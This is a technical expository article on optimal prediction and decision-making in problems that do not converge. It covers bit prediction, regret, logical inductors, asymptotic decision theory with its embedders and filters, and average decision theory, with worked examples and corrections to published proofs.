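# Optimal behaviour in bit prediction and other decision problems that do not converge

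## The bit-prediction game and what it means for a problem to converge

In a repeated decision problem, an agent endlessly repeats the same steps of choosing an action, observing the result and receiving a payoff. Decision theory and learning theory both have procedures for such problems that are proven optimal in the long run, meaning roughly that no rival in some specified set does better. Some of these proofs require the problem to converge, so that after enough rounds one action is right and yields a steady payoff. Many problems never converge, which raises the questions of what an agent should do in them and what would count as optimal.

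The simplest problem that raises the question is guessing a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time.

### The game and its losses

In round n, the agent has seen the first n − 1 bits and commits to an answer about the next one. The bit then appears, and the agent incurs a loss. A predictor is a rule that maps every possible string of past bits to an answer. Its only restriction is that it cannot use future bits; Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, calls such methods non-clairvoyant. The bits can come from any source, including a coin, a formula, or an opponent who has studied the predictor. The survey *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) separates a probabilistic setting, where an unknown random source generates the data, from a deterministic one, where the data are an arbitrary sequence with no underlying probabilities.

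The agent can name a bit, pick one at random (say 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise), or state a probability, like a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain. A randomised guess and a forecast may involve the same number, but in a randomised guess the agent uses it to pick a bit, which is then right or wrong, while in a forecast the number is the whole answer.

The 0-1 loss counts wrong guesses. If the bits are 0110 and the agent guessed 0100, it has lost 1 point in four rounds, an average of 1/4. The payoff is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. For randomised guesses, we use the expected loss. An agent that says 1 with probability 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3 when the bit is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0. Schurz gets the same figures by letting a prediction be any number between 0 and 1 and defining the loss as the distance between the prediction and the bit. Either way,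 an agent that always uses 0.5 loses half a point per round whatever the bits are, provided that the source cannot see the coin toss in advance. An agent that guesses deterministically could lose every round, because the bits could be the opposite of its guesses.

The log loss of a forecast is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 3/4 for a 1 has a loss of about 0.415 if a 1 comes and 2 if a 0 comes. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 either way, and the loss is infinite if the agent gave probability zero to the bit that occurred. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total loss over a string is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. For example, a predictor that always forecasts 3/4 for a 1 gives the string 110 a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64.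 Its total loss is about 2.83, a little better than the 3 from always forecasting 1/2. Merhav and Feder stress that this total is also the ideal length, in bits, of a compressed version of the string, which ties prediction under log loss closely to data compression.

The best policy depends on the loss function. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.7. Under 0-1 loss, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which has an expected loss of 0.3 per round. An agent that matches the frequency by guessing 1 at random 70% of the time has an expected loss of 0.42. Under log loss, the best forecast is 0.7. An agent can therefore play perfectly under 0-1 loss while knowing only that 1 is more likely than 0.

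### Three ways for a problem to settle

A sequence of numbers has a limit L if, for any positive margin, every number from some round on is within that margin of L. The upper limit is the smallest number U such that, for any positive margin, the sequence eventually stays below U plus the margin. The lower limit is the largest number D such that, for any positive margin, the sequence eventually stays above D minus the margin. A sequence confined to a fixed range always has an upper and a lower limit, and it has a limit exactly when the two are equal. The running average after n rounds is the sum of the first n values divided by n. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has upper limit 1 and lower limit 0, so it has no limit, but its running average tends to 1/2.

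"Convergence" of a decision problem can then mean at least these things:

- *Settled action.* From some round on, the same action is best every time.
- *Settled payoffs.* The agent has a list of candidate strategies. For each of them, if the agent adopted it at the start and kept to it, the payoff per round would approach a limit.
- *Settled averages.* The payoff per round of a candidate strategy may jump about for ever, but its running average approaches a limit.

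If payoffs settle, so do their averages, but averages can settle when payoffs don't, as with 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., whose average approaches 1/2. The best action can also settle without the payoffs settling, and vice versa. If the bit is 1 in every round but the prize for a right guess alternates between $1 and $2, the best action never changes but its payoff never settles. If the bits are 010101... and the candidates are "alternate, starting with 0" and its opposite, their payoffs are constant at 1 and 0, but the right action changes every round.

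These distinctions matter for proofs. Asymptotic decision theory, a procedure that picks among models of its environment, originally had an optimality guarantee only for problems in which both actions and payoffs converge. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 restatement, this requirement excluded even bit prediction. Demski, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), replaces it with a condition on averages. An example in the discussion under his post shows why that can be useful. A predictor asks the agent for $100 after one result of a coin toss, and after the other result pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100. An agent that always pays has a constant action, but if it can already work out how each coin fell, its expected payoff varies between tosses, and only the average over many tosses shows that paying is the better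 policy.

### Four sequences

The sequence 1111... settles in every sense, but the following four fail to do so in different ways. The candidate strategies in the table are the two simplest, "always guess 0" and "always guess 1".

| Sequence | Does one guess stay right? | Payoff per round of the two constant strategies | Running average of that payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101... | No | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Settles at 1/2 |
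| Binary digits of pi | No | Jumps between 0 and 1 | Conjectured to settle at 1/2 |
| Fair coin flips | Not in the flips as they fall; in expectation both guesses tie | Expected payoff is 1/2 in every round | Settles at 1/2 with probability 1 |
| Blocks of doubling length | No | Constant within a block, flips at the next | Swings for ever between about 1/3 and 2/3 |

A rule that tracks the average can fail even when the average converges. In the sequence 010101..., the share of 1s tends to 1/2. Schurz considers a rule that guesses whichever bit has been in the majority so far, and guesses 1 in the first round and in ties. This rule is wrong in every round, so a rule that always makes the opposite guess is always right.

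A sequence can be predictable without settling, as the binary digits of pi show. Pi is irrational, so its digits never become constant or fall into a repeating cycle. The share of 1s is conjectured, but not proven, to tend to 1/2. Yet a predictor that contains a program for pi makes no mistakes, and the program can be efficient, since known methods compute the first n digits in time polynomial in n. For this reason, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses digits at positions given by the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function to get digits of pi that look random to an efficient reasoner. Even then, the paper assumes that those digits are hard to predict.

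Fair coin flips look much like pi if you only count digits, but no predictor has an expected 0-1 loss below 1/2 on them in any round. The phrase "with probability 1" in the table allows for exceptions. A fair coin could come up heads for ever, and the average would then converge to the wrong value, but the set of all such exceptional sequences has total probability zero.

The last sequence consists of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, and so on, with each block one round longer than all the earlier blocks combined. The share of 1s is exactly 2/3 at the end of every block of 1s (2/3, 10/15, 42/63, and so on). At the ends of the later blocks of 0s it is 2/7, 10/31, 42/127, and so on, which rises towards 1/3. Each new block roughly doubles the number of rounds, so the new share is about halfway between the old share and the bit that fills the block. Halfway from 1/3 to 1 is 2/3, and halfway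 from 2/3 to 0 is 1/3. The share of 1s therefore has lower limit 1/3 and upper limit 2/3, so neither constant strategy has a long-run average payoff, and the lead between them changes in every block.

This sequence is nevertheless easy to predict. An agent that copies the last bit errs only when a new block starts. Because each block is twice as long as the one before, the agent's average loss tends to zero. The first 20 blocks, for example, contain 1,048,575 rounds and only 19 changes of bit. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, distinguishes learners that are right in every round from some point on from learners whose share of wrong rounds tends to zero. Copying the last bit meets only the second, weaker standard here, whereas a predictor that knows the doubling pattern meets both.

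Garrabrant and colleagues give a related but harder example, in which statements come in blocks of length 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A hard-to-compute digit of pi determines whether the statements in a block are all true or all false, so the proportion of true statements oscillates forever. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. They will then give 50% to a billion true statements in a row and look very badly calibrated, even though they have made no mistake.

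### Rivals and regret

For every sequence, the predictor that outputs exactly that sequence gets every bit right. Merhav and Feder observe that this trivialises the standard of doing as well as the best possible predictor, because in hindsight the best one is always perfect. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, argues that without some assumption about the source, or some restricted set of predictors to compare with, an agent can do no better than forecast 1/2 in every round and ignore the data.

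The agent is compared with a set of predictors fixed in advance, called the benchmark class. This class might contain a few specific rules, or all predictors with a given amount of memory. The agent's regret after n rounds is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any member of the class on the same n bits.

A regret figure means little without knowing the class of strategies it is measured against. Suppose the sequence is 010101... for ten rounds and the class contains only the two constant strategies. Each of them loses 5. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every guess also expects to lose 5, so its expected regret is 0. If the class also includes the alternating predictor that starts with 0, which loses nothing, the coin-tossing agent has an expected regret of 5 for the same guesses. Regret can also be negative, because the agent does not have to belong to the class. Measured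 against the two constant strategies alone, the alternating predictor has a regret of −5.

Regret is useful for problems that do not converge because it is a difference between two losses. On the doubling blocks, the average losses of "always guess 1" and "always guess 0" both oscillate forever. An agent's average loss could still stay close to or below that of the better of the two throughout. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by the number of rounds has a limit superior of at most zero, and this can hold even if neither the agent's average loss nor that of the better strategy converges.

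### Logical inductors

Asymptotic decision theory takes its expectations from a logical inductor, and Demski's procedure can use one too. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. They used a market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. Traders are programs that take the day number and the price history and decide what to buy or sell, in time polynomial in the day number. To judge a trader, we value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above, which means it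 can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. For example, a market that kept the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could buy one share every day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents a day forever.

A computable logical inductor exists, and in any logical inductor the price of each sentence approaches a limit. (If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader would buy low and sell high without end.) A logical inductor can still be used on sequences that never settle, because bit prediction brings a new sentence every day. For 010101..., the price on day n of the sentence "bit n is 1" comes close to 0 when n is odd and close to 1 when n is even, so the forecasts alternate forever even though the price of each sentence settles. The agent cannot adopt one fixed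 price list for good, because *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that no market with the same prices every day is a logical inductor.

### Limits and finite stretches

Changing finitely many terms of a sequence does not change its limit or the limit of its running average. A proof about limits therefore puts no bound on what an agent loses in the first million rounds, or the first billion. For example, if a predictor gets the first million bits wrong and every later bit right, its average 0-1 loss tends to 0, the best possible limit. But that average is still 1/10 after ten million rounds and 1/100 after a hundred million.

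Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone sets all its prices to zero on the 23rd day and changes nothing else. Their theorem also gives no bound on how many days the forecasts may take to come within a given margin of the right values, so an agent that relies on a logical inductor cannot tell from the theorem whether the good behaviour has begun. Knowing how well an agent will have done after a thousand rounds requires an explicit bound that holds for every number of rounds n.

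## Asymptotic decision theory and why bit prediction falls outside its guarantee

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) dates to late 2016, according to one of its inventors in the discussion under *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. An earlier design, which also relied on a logical inductor, rated each action by the inductor's expected payoff conditional on the agent taking it. This estimate can be badly wrong for an action that the agent never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent chooses between $5 and $10. A trader who holds most of the money in the market bets that the payoff will be terrible if the agent takes the $10. The agent relies on the resulting price and takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round.

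The usual fix was to have the agent explore by taking a random action with some small probability. When it does, the trader loses the bet. But exploring is dangerous if a single wrong action can be disastrous, and ADT does not use it.

### Copying the best candidate

ADT replaces the conditional expectation with an embedder, a function that takes an action and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. For an embedder E, E_t(a) is the payoff for taking action a in round t. The function may use random numbers and may be very hard to compute, because the agent only needs the inductor's estimate of its value. The agent also has a finite list of candidate agents, such as "always take the $10".

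With a single embedder, ADT estimates what each candidate's action would earn and copies the candidate with the highest estimate. Mathematicians write "argmax" for the option with the highest value, so the rewrite's term for this copier is the argmax agent for E, or am(E) for short. If Exp_t stands for the inductor's expectation in round t, am(E) takes the action a_t of whichever candidate a has the largest

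Exp_t( E_t(a_t) ).

With several embedders, the agent also needs a way to choose between them. Let U_t be the payoff that the agent actually receives in round t, and let δ_1, δ_2, ... be positive thresholds that shrink to zero. For each embedder, the agent compares the payoff that the embedder assigns to ADT's own action with the payoff that it expects to receive:

gap_t(E) = | Exp_t( E_t(ADT_t) ) − Exp_t( U_t ) |.

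The "reality filter" R_t(E) is 0 if this gap is δ_t or more, and it rises continuously towards 1 as the gap closes. ADT selects the embedder with the largest

R_t(E) × Exp_t( E_t(am(E)_t) )

and acts as that embedder's argmax agent. So it discards embedders that are wrong about its own payoff, and of those that remain it uses the one in which the best candidate would earn the most.

Suppose there are two levers. Embedder E estimates a payoff of 0.6 for the left lever and 0.3 for the right, while embedder F estimates 0.2 and 0.9. If E is correct, ADT starts with F, because 0.9 is the highest estimate, and pulls the right lever, but receives only 0.3. Once the inductor has learned this, F fails the filter, and ADT switches to E and pulls the left lever. ADT chooses optimistically because an agent that acts on an overestimate discovers the error, whereas an agent that avoids a lever because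 of an underestimate may never discover it.

The scheme works only if the filter keeps the correct embedder. The rewrite proves that gap_t(E) tends to zero if the payoffs come from running E on ADT's actions with fresh random numbers. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the cheaper of the two quantities and selling the more expensive one, since the luck in individual payoffs would cancel out over many rounds. The proof requires the inductor to have, by the next round, a theorem that places U_t within a narrow interval.

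The rewrite judges agents by asymptotic dominance. Agent a dominates agent b on embedder E if

upper limit, as t → ∞, of (1/t) × Σ_{i=1..t} ( E_i(b_i) − E_i(a_i) ) ≤ 0.

In other words, a has sublinear regret relative to b. Nothing in this definition requires actions or payoffs to converge.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The main success of ADT, according to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, is a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor forecasts what the agent will do, but the agent has more computing power and can work out the forecast before it acts. The agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2. It also gets $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor gave to action 1. If that probability is p, the two actions pay

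action 1: 1,000,000p
action 2: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Action 2 pays $1,000 more than action 1 whatever the forecast. But once the predictor has learned how an agent behaves, an agent that always takes action 2 gets $1,000 a round, while one that always takes action 1 gets $1,000,000.

An agent that explores at random settles on action 2. The predictor cannot foresee the exploration steps, so p stays the same whichever action the agent tries, and action 2 always earns more in the agent's data. As the agent takes action 2 more often, the predictor gives less probability to action 1, and the large prize disappears. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure with a predictor exactly as powerful as the agent.

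ADT does better because its embedder also contains the predictor. When it evaluates "always take action 1", the embedder inserts that strategy both where the agent acts and where the predictor makes its forecast, and returns $1,000,000. For "always take action 2", it returns $1,000. The argmax agent therefore copies "always take action 1", the inductor learns that it does so, and the embedder's value for the argmax agent rises to $1,000,000. If ADT learns to use this embedder, it takes action 1 permanently. The rewrite also expresses about 90% confidence that ADT would succeed at Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that the traveller will pay him afterwards.

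### Bit prediction and the original conditions

The 2016 paper also contained an optimality theorem, which stated that the argmax agent dominates every candidate on its list. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* restates them, the paper required:

- *Continuous embedders.* If the actions of two agents are nearly the same, so are their payoffs.
- *Convergent candidates.* Each candidate's probabilities for the various actions approach fixed values.
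- *Convergent payoffs.* If an agent's probabilities converge, so does the payoff that each embedder gives it.
- *A continuous argmax.* The agent mixes the candidates in proportions that change smoothly with their expected payoffs, and does not jump to whichever is slightly ahead.

In the bit-prediction game, let q be the probability that the agent guesses 1. Under 0-1 loss, changing q by 0.01 changes the expected payoff by 0.01, so the embedder is continuous. A continuous argmax causes no difficulty either, because an agent that mixes two predictors half and half gets the average of their expected payoffs.

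The requirement that candidates converge excludes most useful predictors. "Always guess 1" and "guess 1 with probability 0.7" both meet it. A predictor that alternates between 0 and 1 does not, and one that copies the last bit does so only if the bits eventually stop changing. Even if the list is restricted to constant strategies, their payoffs may not converge. The payoff of "always guess 1" is the current bit, so it converges only if the bits do. The only constant strategy whose payoff converges on every sequence is guessing at random with q = 1/2.

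Relabelling the actions as "repeat the last bit" and "guess its opposite" helps in special cases. On 010101..., guessing the opposite is right in every round after the first, so both actions have constant payoffs from then on and the conditions hold. On 001001001..., neither payoff converges. On the blocks of doubling length, repeating the last bit is wrong in a vanishing share of rounds, but its payoff still has no limit because it drops to 0 at the start of every block.

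Whether a problem converges also depends on what the agent can compute before it acts. In the coin-toss problem where a predictor sometimes asks for $100, an agent that always pays expects a steady $4,950 per toss (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) as long as it cannot work out how the coins fell. Once it can, the problem no longer converges, as a commenter on *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* pointed out. ADT then refuses to pay, because it maximises the expected payoff of the current round.

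The same holds for bits. If the inductor cannot compute a digit of pi in time, it assigns both constant guesses a value of about 1/2 in every round, and the problem looks convergent. With a faster inductor, the values jump between 0 and 1. So for constant guesses, the conditions can hold on a sequence that never converges, but only while the agent cannot tell the rounds apart. They fail once it knows enough to do better than a constant guess. Demski replied in the same discussion that ADT can handle only problems in which the best strategy is to make the same move every time.

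### A mixture worse than either of its parts

The original theorem was wrong even for convergent problems. Its proof sorts the candidates into groups with equal expected payoffs in the limit. The continuous argmax does eventually mix only candidates from the top group. But the proof's next step, that this mixture acts like any single member of the group, does not follow, because two candidates can earn the same payoff with quite different actions.

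*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a counterexample. The agent must make the same move as an opponent, and the opponent's probabilities always equal the agent's own. If the agent makes the first of two moves with probability q, and the two players draw independently, they match with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

The payoff is 1 for each of the two constant strategies. But the continuous argmax weights equally good candidates equally, so it plays q = 1/2 and earns only 1/2. The game meets all the original conditions, since the candidates and their payoffs are constant and the embedder is continuous. The payoff here is a curve in q that is lowest at q = 1/2, whereas in bit prediction it is a straight line, so the same mixing would not lower the payoff there.

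According to the rewrite, the theorem cannot be fixed. A commenter who had first thought the proof might be valid accepted that there was an error, but added that something like the proof could still work.

### The evil box problem

The rewrite allows candidates and payoffs that do not converge, so it admits bit prediction, but it also admits opponents who exploit its ordinary argmax rule. Its example is a version of the evil problem, credited to drnickbone, with one plain box and one shiny box. The shiny box itself is worth $10 to the agent. The opponent predicts which box a particular decision procedure would take, leaves that box empty and puts $1,000 in the other. An agent that uses the procedure therefore always gets an empty box, while any other agent can work out which box is full.

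The problem is fair by the 2016 paper's definition, because any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. Anyone who takes the full box gets the $1,000, however they reached their decision.

Suppose the opponent targets the argmax agent, whose candidates are "always plain" and "always shiny". Whenever the inductor expects the argmax agent to take the plain box, the shiny box looks better, and vice versa. The choice therefore becomes unpredictable, at a frequency where the two candidates look equally good. If the argmax agent takes the shiny box with probability s, "always plain" earns 1,000s on average and "always shiny" earns 1,000(1 − s) + 10. These are equal at s = 0.505, where each earns $505. The argmax agent itself earns only the value of the shiny box 50.5% of the time, or about $5. (The rewrite gives 50.25% and $502.50, which do not quite balance for a $10 box.)

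Without the $10, this is a bit-prediction game. The agent guesses which box is full, and the opponent sets the bit to the opposite of the agent's guess. The argmax agent is wrong in every round, while each constant guess is right about half the time, so the agent's regret grows by about half a point per round.

According to the commenter who accepted the error in the proof, nobody can build this problem for the original version of ADT. The original theorem concerned the limit of the agent's actions as an accuracy parameter goes to zero. This limit need not be computable, so an opponent inside the embedder cannot compute it. The original agents could also randomise their moves. The rewrite's author disliked this because it assumes perfect randomness, and preferred to treat randomising as an action that consults a random-number generator in the environment, which might be correlated with other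 things.

The rewrite then tries another definition of fairness. An embedder E is "regret-free" if no other embedder F gives an argmax agent that does better on E than E's own:

lower limit of [ Exp_t( E_t(am(E)_t) ) − Exp_t( E_t(am(F)_t) ) ] ≥ 0 for every F.

The evil problem fails this test because an agent with certain false beliefs about the world would escape the opponent. If the opponent instead punishes whoever is choosing, the problem passes, and every procedure earns $0 or $10. The author still found the definition inadequate, because a problem can pass and yet single out some procedure other than argmax for punishment.

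### Does ADT crash into itself?

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves and worst if he doesn't. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that two ADT agents would both go straight. It considers three embedders, which differ in the opponent that a candidate faces:

| Embedder | Who drives the other car? |
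|---|---|
| Copy | The same candidate |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that believes it is facing the candidate |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that believes it is facing another ADT agent, whoever it really faces |

If the candidate is ADT itself, all three describe the real game, so all three pass the reality filter. Under the spoofer, an agent that always goes straight does very well, because its opponent learns to swerve. ADT optimistically picks the spoofer and goes straight. The other driver reasons the same way, so they crash.

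The post attributes the failure to the filter, which can accept an embedder that is right about what ADT earns but wrong about the strategy ADT ends up copying. It proposes testing the embedder on that strategy too. The post also suggests that this change might turn ADT into something like the older exploration-based design, which would presumably fail on Agent Simulates Predictor again.

According to the rewrite, the crash argument was mistaken. Suppose the agents settle on going straight. They then crash every time, while the spoofer still gives a high payoff for going straight. Since ADT now also goes straight, the spoofer is wrong about ADT's payoff and fails the filter. The remaining two embedders both favour swerving, which contradicts the assumption.

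A commenter replied that this treats the embedder as a function of actions, whereas the original embedders took whole agents. An embedder that takes whole agents can give a high payoff to a simple program that never swerves and the crash payoff to ADT, even if both always go straight, and the filter will never catch it. The original continuity condition rules out such an embedder, because it requires agents with nearly identical actions to get nearly identical payoffs. The two sides ended close to agreement. Whether ADT crashes depends on whether discontinuous embedders are allowed, and if they are, the original optimality proof would not apply to chicken anyway.

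Chicken is a problem even without the spoofer. The rewrite replaced the failed theorem with a conjecture that, if all the embedders are regret-free, ADT dominates am(E) for every embedder E whose filter value stays above some positive number. It then tested the conjecture on a game of Chicken that gives 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other driver swerves, and 0 for a crash. In this test, ADT has only the copy and delusion embedders.

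Under the copy embedder, a driver who swerves with probability s earns 0.8s + s(1 − s), which has a maximum of 0.81 at s = 0.9. If ADT reliably used this embedder, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time. Going straight would then be worth 0.9 under the delusion embedder, so ADT would switch to that one. If ADT reliably used the delusion embedder, it would go straight whenever it expected the other driver to swerve more than 80% of the time, and swerve otherwise. The value would settle at 0.8, so ADT would switch back to the copy embedder, which is worth 0.81.

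The remaining possibility is that ADT mixes unpredictably, using the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. The inductor then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the other driver swerving, so going straight under the delusion embedder also looks worth 0.81. But the two drivers are identical and always pick the same embedder. In 90% of rounds they use copy and earn 0.81, and in the other 10% they both go straight and crash. They average 0.729 forever, although each embedder looks worth 0.81. The author was only moderately sure that this is the only stable outcome, and had not proved that the delusion embedder is regret-free. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) stated that the game is a counterexample to the conjecture.

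### A second filter

The title of that October 2018 post refers to two ways of valuing an action. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what would happen if one set it from outside, much as an embedder does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values it by what to expect given the news that the agent takes it. The two values differ in the chicken game. Plugging "go straight" into the delusion embedder gives 0.81. But if ADT is using the delusion embedder, so is the other driver, and the expected payoff is 0.

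The conditional figure is the better guide here, but ADT cannot simply switch to it, because a rich trader could then manipulate the price of an option that the agent never takes, as with the $5 and $10. The post's solution is to weight the disagreement by how likely the agent is to use the embedder. To pass the new filter, an embedder E must keep

(probability that ADT uses E) × | value of am(E) plugged into E − value of ADT in E, given that ADT uses E |

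below a shrinking threshold. The delusion embedder scores 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and fails. The copy embedder scores 0 and passes. An embedder that the agent almost never uses passes automatically, since its probability is close to zero, so no trader can keep it out by manipulating the conditional price. The 0.081 is also exactly what the agent was losing per round, the difference between 0.81 and 0.729.

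The post also strengthens the reality filter, which now compares the embedder with reality separately for each choice that ADT is likely to make. With both filters in place, it proves that ADT has sublinear regret relative to am(E) if E is on the list and satisfies four conditions:

- The average difference between the inductor's expectation of the payoff U_t and the payoff itself tends to zero.
- The same holds for the payoff of am(E) under E.
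- E passes the reality filter in the limit.
- E passes the new filter in the limit.

The condition on am(E) is restrictive, because an agent that isn't acting as am(E) may get very little feedback about how am(E) would have done. The condition on U_t is milder, and holds if one modifies the inductor so that each trader has access to the worst possible value of its holdings.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that ADT keeps expecting to earn noticeably less than am(E). If an embedder that ADT has a real chance of using clearly fails a filter, its score is zero. ADT would then prefer E, unless am(E) earns almost nothing, in which case the shortfall is small. A trader could make money by betting that ADT will not use the failing embedder, so this case can arise only finitely often. If all the likely embedders pass, each yields roughly the payoff it offers, and ADT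 chose it because it offered at least about as much as E. ADT therefore earns about as much as am(E), which contradicts the assumption.

This theorem no longer requires actions or payoffs to converge, so in principle it covers bit prediction. If the bits are 010101... and the list includes an embedder that describes them correctly, ADT can match an agent that uses that embedder from the start. But the theorem compares ADT with am(E) rather than with the individual candidates, which the 2016 theorem used. In the evil box game without the $10, if ADT is given only the correct embedder, ADT and am(E) are the same agent. The regret between them is therefore zero and the theorem holds, even though ADT guesses wrong in every round and "always guess 1" is right about half the time.

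### Too many embedders

All of these results assume a finite list of embedders, and the optimistic rule fails badly without that assumption. The rewrite gives an example with a button and an infinite series of embedders. In the first, the button always gives a payoff of 1. In the second, it gives one electric shock and then a payoff of 1 on every later press. In the third, it gives two shocks before the payoffs begin, and so on. If the button in fact always gives a shock, each press refutes one more embedder, but there is always another in which the payoffs start with the next press, so the agent keeps pressing for ever. A commenter suggested penalising more complex embedders, as some algorithms for choosing among infinitely many slot machines do.

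The list could instead grow slowly, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes obstacles to this. As the list grows, the agent may spread its choices over more and more embedders, so a trader who bets against a bad one wins less each time, perhaps too little to rule it out. Each embedder may also make some errors without failing a filter, and these errors add up. If the list gains one embedder per round, the thresholds must shrink faster than 1/t to keep the total error small. But if they shrink too fast, the correct embedder fails as well, because the inductor needs time to learn that it is correct. The author suspected that this learning might be slower than any computable rate, and considered this the largest obstacle.

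The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also follow hypotheses that promise high rewards, but they keep testing hypotheses about how to act and follow those that have delivered the rewards they promised.

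## Judging strategies by their average payoff so far

Average decision theory, from Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, compares strategies by their average payoff over all earlier rounds, whereas ADT uses only the payoff it expects in the current round. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small positive margin ε. Before each round, it calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another one's average is more than ε higher, in which case it switches to that one.

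Let Ū_n(B) be the average payoff over the first n rounds if the agent had always acted like B. Before round n, the agent switches from X to Y if

Ū_{n−1}(Y) > Ū_{n−1}(X) + ε.

With ε = 0.1, for example, an agent whose strategy has averaged 0.50 ignores a rival at 0.58 but switches to one at 0.61.

Demski assumes a trusted set of axioms that determines what the agent would have earned under another strategy. In bit prediction, these payoffs are usually easy to work out, because one can keep the bits the same and change only the guesses. The averages stop at round n − 1 because the payoff in round n typically depends on the choice the agent is about to make. If the past payoffs are also too hard to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of them, and the same guarantee holds.

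### The theorem and its proof

A sequence of decision problems is *independent* if the agent's action in one problem never affects the payoff in another. Bit prediction is independent as long as the bits don't depend on the guesses.

The theorem needs only a weaker condition, called *tail-dependence*. The sequence is tail-dependent if, whenever two strategies take the same actions from some round on and the average payoff of one has a limit, the average payoff of the other has the same limit. Independent problems with bounded payoffs meet this condition, because finitely many different actions change only finitely many payoffs, whose effect on the average shrinks to zero. A game in which each wrong guess also lowers the agent's payoffs in the next ten rounds is tail-dependent but not independent. The condition fails if one early mistake can do permanent damage, and Demski notes that the agent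 would ignore such damage when choosing.

The theorem states that if the sequence is tail-dependent and the average payoff of every strategy on the list has a limit, then the agent's own average has a limit too, and

lim Ū_n(agent) ≥ lim Ū_n(B) − ε for every B on the list.

The proof uses a point after which no strategy's average will ever again move by as much as ε/2. Demski concludes that the agent will not switch after this point, which is slightly too strong. With ε = 0.1, for example, the current strategy's average might stay at 0.50 while another's rises from 0.59 to 0.61. That rise is only 0.02, but it triggers a switch.

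The proof is easy to repair. At the moment of a late switch, the new strategy's average is more than ε higher than the old one's. Neither average can move by ε/2 afterwards, so every late switch takes the agent to a strategy with a higher limit. On a finite list, this can happen only finitely many times.

Let X be the strategy the agent ends up with. From some round on, the agent acts exactly like X, so by tail-dependence the agent's average payoff has the same limit as X's. No rival's limit can be more than ε higher, because otherwise the rival's average would eventually trigger another switch.

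### What averaging gains

The original conditions for ADT excluded the sequence 010101.... The theorem covers it because a strategy's average payoff can converge even when its actions or payoffs do not. An agent whose list contains the two constant strategies and the alternating one soon switches to the alternating one and then makes no more mistakes.

The condition on averages also covers the string 001001001... as a problem. In the long run, repeating the last bit is right in a third of the rounds and guessing its opposite is right in two thirds, so both averages have limits. Demski remarked in the discussion under the post that the condition allows for problems in which the best strategy is complicated.

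The margin prevents endless switching between strategies that are about equally good. Take the string

0 11 00 11 00 11 00 ...

and an agent that starts with "always guess 1", has "always guess 0" as its only alternative, and uses ε = 0. After the first bit, 0 is ahead and the agent switches to it. Two 1s follow, which put 1 ahead, so the agent switches back just in time for two 0s. It is wrong in every round, although both constant strategies have averages that tend to 1/2.

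With ε = 0.1, the agent is wrong in the first eleven rounds. But neither bit is ever ahead by more than one, so after n rounds the averages differ by at most 1/n. From round 10 onwards, this difference is too small to make the agent switch, so it keeps guessing 0 and is right in half of the remaining rounds.

With no margin, the rule is essentially the one known in learning theory as follow-the-leader, though versions differ in how they treat ties. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which two strategies lose points in alternate rounds and follow-the-leader's regret after T rounds is about T/2. Schurz's majority rule fails on 010101... for the same reason.

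Demski doubted that one could remove either the margin ε or the restriction to a finite list. If the agent knew that exactly one strategy on the list was optimal, it could use ε = 0, because strategies can keep overtaking each other forever only if their average payoffs have the same limit.

### The doubling blocks

On the blocks of doubling length (one 0, two 1s, four 0s, and so on), neither constant strategy has a limiting average, so the theorem does not apply with these two candidates. Suppose ε is so close to zero that the agent in effect follows the leader. After 15 rounds, the string contains ten 1s and five 0s, and the next block is sixteen 0s. The agent keeps guessing 1 until the 0s outnumber the 1s, so it gets six wrong and ten right. It gets 12 wrong and 20 right in the next block, and 22 wrong and 42 right in the one after that.

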